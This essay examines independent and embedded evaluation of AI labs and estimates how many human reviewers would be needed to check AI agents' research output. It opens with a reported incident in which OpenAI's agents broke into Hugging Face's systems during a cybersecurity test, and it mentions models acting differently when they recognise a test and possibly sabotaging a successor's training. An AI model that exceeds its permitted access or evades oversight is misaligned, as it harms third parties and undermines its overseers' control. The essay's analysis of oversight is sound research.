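In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident from inside OpenAI and describe their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

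The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report ten days later. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

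OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added a much broader set. Wijk and colleagues expanded and revised their report significantly after each return visit, so the first version would have given readers a much poorer account of the incident.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would also require running the models in similar situations and searching the training data for related incidents.

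Even with access, the investigators didn't have time to read everything. Many of the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages and made errors that the team didn't notice for some time. The investigators also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Outsiders who need a company's permission to return are less independent than they look, even if the company doesn't pay them.

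### Promises of employee-like access

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while the company is still using it internally, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

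Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also required evaluators to get written approval before publishing and to treat anything they learned from an unreleased model as confidential. The effect on a report could be small. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an open model, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper, and METR's conclusions didn't change.

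In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings.

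Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also hired Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

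OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

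| Evaluator | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and records, and mainly pre-approved staff | Redactions, and nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
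| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

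Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual assessors and the staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. In Transluce's case, OpenAI says the purpose of approval is to check for security risks and conflicts of interest, so it isn't necessarily a way to exclude critics.

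The small number of reviewers is a problem at both companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic's main internal platform alone runs about 5,000 agents for each METR evaluator. Six people can still investigate a few important claims in depth if they choose the claims themselves.

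### What deep access has produced so far

A separate METR project, begun before Anthropic's September promise, shows what outsiders can learn and how little of it they may be able to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. METR had data on unreleased models, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it lacked unrestricted access to the models themselves.

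METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The same access let METR disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgement would have been much harder to make from the public report alone.

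### The auditor in the White House accord

In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of meeting this commitment. The accord is voluntary, and the companies still choose who examines them.

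A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, so an auditor of AI safety has much less to check against. An auditor could still confirm that a laboratory follows its own procedures, for example that two experts read each result they approved. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the experts were right.

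### Reasons for secrecy and openness

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish also argues that publishing exactly what is speeding up the company's research could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

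McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell when it applies. A redaction that stops rivals from going faster also protects Anthropic's lead, so the company would have a motive to redact the passage even if doing so had no effect on safety. An evaluator who has seen the redacted passage can judge whether the reason is genuine, so the right to question redactions publicly is especially valuable.

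Alignment researchers have another reason for secrecy, because a published test of honesty may end up in the next model's training data and stop working. Open scrutiny can also be as slow as it was with Heartbleed, but a laboratory may have only weeks to decide whether to release a system.

These reasons don't apply equally to all the work. A method that makes a small open model less sycophantic isn't very dangerous or very valuable to a rival, and Anthropic's researchers published many such methods in August. The final safety judgement relies much more on unreleased models, internal incidents and details of training. A laboratory could therefore publish most of its alignment methods and use closed review for the evidence it can't release, as long as the closed reviewers can tell the public what they couldn't check.

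### Combining closed and open review

In one mixed design, an inner group has full access and gives different readers different versions of its report. Transluce's agreement follows part of this design. The public will get a redacted report, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete one. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) puts great weight on Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or couldn't look for one.

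The inner group could also rotate. Krell notes that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners, which makes it harder for examiners to grow too close to the people they examine. But each newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems. If that takes a month, someone who stays for a year spends a twelfth of their time learning, while someone who stays for six weeks spends most of it. Replacing two members of a six-person group every four months would let each member serve for a year.

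Delaying publication would let more people see the evidence once it is less sensitive. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors already include time to fix problems before findings are published. A fixed deadline would stop a company from using this time to postpone bad news indefinitely. Redacted evidence could also become public after an agreed period. In one of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, which may cover much of what outsiders would want to see.

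Publication alone won't attract readers, so a laboratory could pay a reward for each serious error. Suppose that 2% of results contain one, and a careful reader takes five hours and finds half of the errors. A reader then has a 1% chance of finding an error in any one result. If readers value their time at $100 an hour, the reward has to be at least

$$\frac{5 \times \$100}{0.02 \times 0.5} = \$50{,}000$$

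If the laboratory also planted errors in another 10% of the results, and told readers so, a reward of about $8,300 would be enough. The laboratory would also learn what share of the planted errors readers find. In both cases it would pay an average of $500 for each careful reading, about the same as hiring the readers directly. But it would pay only for errors that people found, and it would reach people it would not have thought to hire.

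Somebody has to decide whether a claimed error is real. In 2018 Scholze and Stix described what they considered a fundamental flaw in Mochizuki's theory, yet in 2023 the Japanese entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a paper showing one. A laboratory that judged claims against its own research would have a reason to reject them, so reviewers from outside the laboratory should decide. They would also need time to read the false claims that a large reward attracts.

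## How large and how diverse the group would need to be

Nobody seems to have published a calculation of how many reviewers would be needed, either inside a laboratory or outside it. The forum post *Ten people on the inside* imagines ten people at an AI company who worry about catastrophic risk. It argues that ten is much better than zero, and that outsiders could multiply their effect. But ten is a guess at how many such people a careless company might employ, and their main job in the scenario is to introduce safety measures. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic and AGMAI's nine mathematicians show how many people organisations have managed to assemble, which may be far from the number the work requires.

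### From workload to headcount

A rough estimate can start from the hours of work:

$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{results per week} \times \text{share needing human review} \times \text{hours per review} \times \text{reviewers per result}}{\text{review hours per person per week}}$$

Take the earlier example of 500 results a week, five hours per review and 20 review hours per person, and let three people review each result. If people have to review everything, the laboratory needs

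$$\frac{500 \times 1 \times 5 \times 3}{20} = 375 \text{ reviewers}$$

If only 10% of results need human review, the group needs 38 reviewers, and if 2% do, it needs 8. Only the share of results that people read differs between these estimates, so someone who wants eight reviewers and someone who wants hundreds may agree about how long a review takes and how many people should review each result, and disagree only about that share.

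Eight people might not cover every subject, though. Suppose the laboratory's research falls into eight specialities, each speciality needs three reviewers, and each person can cover two specialities. The group then needs at least $8 \times 3 / 2 = 12$ people, and better triage can't reduce that number. The workload would require more than 12 people only if they reviewed more than 3.2% of results. Twelve people have 240 review hours a week, and reviewing 2% of results takes 150. They could use the other 90 hours to give 18 randomly chosen results one reading each.

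The laboratory also needs a reserve for illness, leave and departures. Adding 25% keeps the group at full strength when a fifth of its members are away.

| Share of results people review | Workload alone | With the minimum for coverage | With a 25% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 10% | 38 | 38 | 48 |
| 100% | 375 | 375 | 469 |

The reserve would not protect the laboratory from a dispute that drove out half the group at once.

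### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

Most of the inputs are guesses. The table below starts from the 10% case, which needs 38 reviewers before any reserve, and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Reviewers needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share needing human review | 10% | 2% to 100% | 8 to 375 | Guess |
| Hours per review | 5 | 2.5 to 24 | 19 to 180 | Measured for journal referees |
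| Results per week | 500 | 200 to 2,000 | 15 to 150 | Guess, and partly a choice |
| Reviewers per result | 3 | 1 to 5 | 13 to 63 | Choice |
| Review hours per person per week | 20 | 30 to 10 | 25 to 75 | Guess |

The share has the largest effect, but the length of a review also matters a lot. Journal referees typically spend five hours on a review, and they miss most planted errors. If a proper check takes three working days, as Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for their agents' papers, even the 2% case needs 36 people, not counting the reserve. So a very small group needs both excellent triage and fairly quick reviews.

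Two examples show what share of a system's output people read in practice. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and selected 77 results by automated grading. Its developers obtained expert reviews of 15 of these results, or about a fifth. People read a larger share of ScientistTwo's papers, but both shares reflect how much reviewing the developers could arrange rather than how much was needed.

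People can also waste time checking results that were selected as promising. In another project that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an AI system screened 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful.

The laboratory partly controls how many results it produces. Five hundred a week is roughly what 40 copies of Gusev and Bernal Neira's single machine would produce, and the laboratory could run fewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of material stays above reviewers' capacity, and recommends limiting what enters review. Twelve people reviewing 10% of results can keep up with 160 results a week. A company racing its rivals may not accept that limit.

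The required group size also depends on what a laboratory counts as one result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, count "contributions", each of which may combine hundreds of agent runs that serve one purpose. This leaves fewer results to review, but each review takes longer, so it saves time only if the runs have a lot in common.

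An AI reviewer could take one of the three places on each panel. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, and a second human raised 25.8%. With two people and one AI system per result, the 10% case needs 25 people instead of 38. Replacing a second person on each panel would reduce that by another 12 or 13 people, but AI reviewers often repeat each other, so the panel would probably lose more from the second replacement than from the first.

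### How many flaws would still escape

The headcount says nothing about how many errors get through. A serious flaw escapes if triage never sends it to a person, or if the panel reads the result and misses it. If triage leaves 20% of serious flaws unseen and a panel of three similar reviewers misses 30% of the rest, the share that escapes is

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.44$$

or 44%. Replacing one of the three with an outsider cut the panel's misses to 20% in the earlier model of shared blind spots. With that mixed panel, 36% of flaws escape.

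| Flaws that triage leaves unseen | Escape with three similar reviewers | Escape with a mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| None (people read everything) | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 37% | 28% |
| 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

At 20%, even a panel that never made a mistake would let a fifth of the flaws through. Enlarging the panel also takes many more people than mixing it. A panel of ten similar reviewers misses about as many flaws as a mixed panel of three, so 36% would still escape, but the 10% case would need 125 people before the reserve instead of 38. The largest group in the estimate, 469 similar people reviewing everything in panels of three, would do only slightly better, letting 30% of flaws escape compared with 36% for 48 people in mixed panels.

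These percentages all depend on guesses about triage and blind spots. The model assumes that each of the three similar reviewers finds 40% of flaws. If each found 30%, as the medical journals' referees did, 52% of flaws would escape.

The triage figure is also hard to combine with a very small group. Suppose ten of the 500 results each contain one serious flaw. To see 80% of the flaws, people must review eight of the flawed results. If they review 50 results, the other 42 can be sound, but if they review only ten, just two can be, which requires AI tools that can nearly pick out the flawed results by themselves. A group that small would more plausibly read only the results on which the safety assessment depends and accept flaws elsewhere.

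People could use disagreement between tools to choose what to read. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes that several tools check each claim separately, working from the original statement so that they don't copy each other's misreadings. People then settle ambiguous claims and mismatches. In a small trial with two claims, the system split an ambiguous claim into two possible meanings, then disproved one and proved the other. This could make human review much faster. But if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the tools will agree and people will have no reason to check it.

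### Random checks of what people would not otherwise read

Extra reviewers can't catch flaws in results they are never sent, so they have to spend some of their time on results that triage has passed over. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when unflagged cases also got ordinary review. Even perfect flagging did not reveal the kinds of error that the AI couldn't detect.

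Random checks also measure how well triage works. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults in AI systems, two people separately reviewed 600 records that an initial screening had excluded. They found four that should have been included, which implies that about 45 of all 6,729 exclusions were wrong. The plausible range was 14 to 111, so the screening had caught between 70% and 95% of the relevant faults.

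A laboratory would face similar uncertainty. If one person reads each of 20 results a week, chosen at random from the 450 that triage passes over in the 10% case, the reading takes 100 hours a week. That requires five more people and raises the group from 48 to 54, including the reserve. If two flawed results get past triage each week and each reader finds 40% of flaws, there is a 63% chance that three months of checks will find nothing. If triage is failing badly and eight get past each week, that chance falls to 16%. Finding nothing for three months is therefore some evidence that triage isn't failing badly, but it can't show that triage is good. Planting flawed results among the agents' output would test triage much faster.

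The same arithmetic applies to audits of people. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question research teams about work they have accepted, without AI assistance, and to pause the work if nobody on the team understands it. If teams would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 audits every three months have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If teams would fail 2%, the chance drops to 29%, and reaching 99% would take 228 audits.

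*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the 20% a target instead of a guess. The method gives every AI decision a confidence score. A person reviews each decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a small random share of the others. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold a lot, so people review more decisions, while an error found among the low scores lowers it slightly. With a 20% target and a 5% spot-check rate, the increase is 75 times as large as the decrease.

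Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors nobody reviews approaches the target even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more reviewing. After $n$ errors, the share differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $\gamma$ is the spot-check rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With a 5% spot-check rate, the second term alone is $20/n$, so the guarantee comes within five percentage points of the target only after at least 400 errors. At ten flawed results a week, that takes 40 weeks. The proof also assumes that a reviewer always recognises an error. If the panel misses 30% of what it reads, hitting the 20% target exactly would still let 44% escape.

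Gusev and Bernal Neira would use random audits to decide which work needs people. Agents could take over judging one kind of result once audits with the current model showed that they judged it no worse than people did. People would resume judging it if a later audit showed otherwise. The share in the staffing formula would then come from evidence about each kind of result, and the group could shrink or grow as that share changed.

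### How many members should come from elsewhere

If each panel of three has one outsider, a third of the group must be outsiders, or five of 15 and 16 of 48. The first outsider on a panel brings most of the benefit. In the blind-spot model, the first lowers the share of flaws that escape from 44% to 36%, and a second lowers it only to 32%. The model overstates even this smaller benefit, because its outsiders have no blind spots of their own.

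These people need to differ in ways that affect what they notice. A group that recruits five outsiders with the same speciality can't put one on every panel, so in the example each of the eight specialities needs at least one person who learned to judge the work elsewhere. A statistician might cover two specialities where agents run many experiments, and someone who assesses evidence in nuclear safety might help with safety cases. Both would need enough training to follow the argument.

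For the final safety judgement, the number of outsiders matters more than the number of hours. Such judgements are rare, so the staffing formula gives almost no workload and a handful of people could do the reading, but an assumption they all share could decide the verdict.

### Whether enough people exist

Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. It isn't clear which jobs she included, and some may have little to do with alignment research.

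A group of 469 would be larger than all four companies' safety staff combined, on that count, and would include more than three-quarters of the field's roughly 600 researchers. One group of 48 is only 8% of the field. If each of the four companies had its own group of 48, they would need 192 people, nearly a third of the field, and each person would spend half of a 40-hour week reviewing.

If one in five people in the field were good judges, there would be about 120. Four groups of 15 would need 60 of them, while four groups of 48 would need 192, more than exist. Recruiting a third of each larger group from outside the field would reduce that to 128, which is still slightly too many. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and nobody has a test that could measure it. But the comparison suggests that companies with the larger groups would have to share reviewers, train new ones or limit how much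 research their agents produce.

### When each view would be right

About 15 experts would be enough, with time left for random checks, if people needed to review no more than about 3% of results and could identify those results without reading the rest. Five-hour reviews would also have to be thorough enough for the decisions that depend on them. This is most plausible for crisp tasks, such as testing whether a new training method reduces sycophancy on a benchmark the agents haven't seen.

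A small group of experts would not be enough if reviewers kept finding serious flaws in random checks of work that triage had not selected for review, or if a proper review took days. The laboratory would then need 50 to several hundred reviewers, or would have to produce far fewer results. Adding reviewers would help only if they could recognise the flaws when they saw them.

Adding reviewers would not solve the problem if none of them could see most of the remaining flaws. In the earlier example of an agent trained for approval, reviewers could recognise only four of the 24 errors that remained. If panels of three similar people read everything that agent produced, and each person found half of the recognisable errors, about 85% of the errors would escape. Panels of ten would do hardly any better. Replacing one of the three with an outsider who could find half of all the errors would cut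 this to 44%, which is a reason to change who reviews the work if such an outsider exists. If nobody can recognise the errors, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for some hard-to-supervise tasks, the laboratory needs better methods of judging the work or a different kind of evidence.

All three conditions could hold in the same laboratory for different tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help distinguish them. Non-experts would work with agents on research problems whose solutions are known to the organisers but too recent for the agents to have learned. The organisers would vary how the teams are structured and how they review results. Running the experiment with alignment experts as well would show how much each additional reviewer, and each outsider, improves the verdict.
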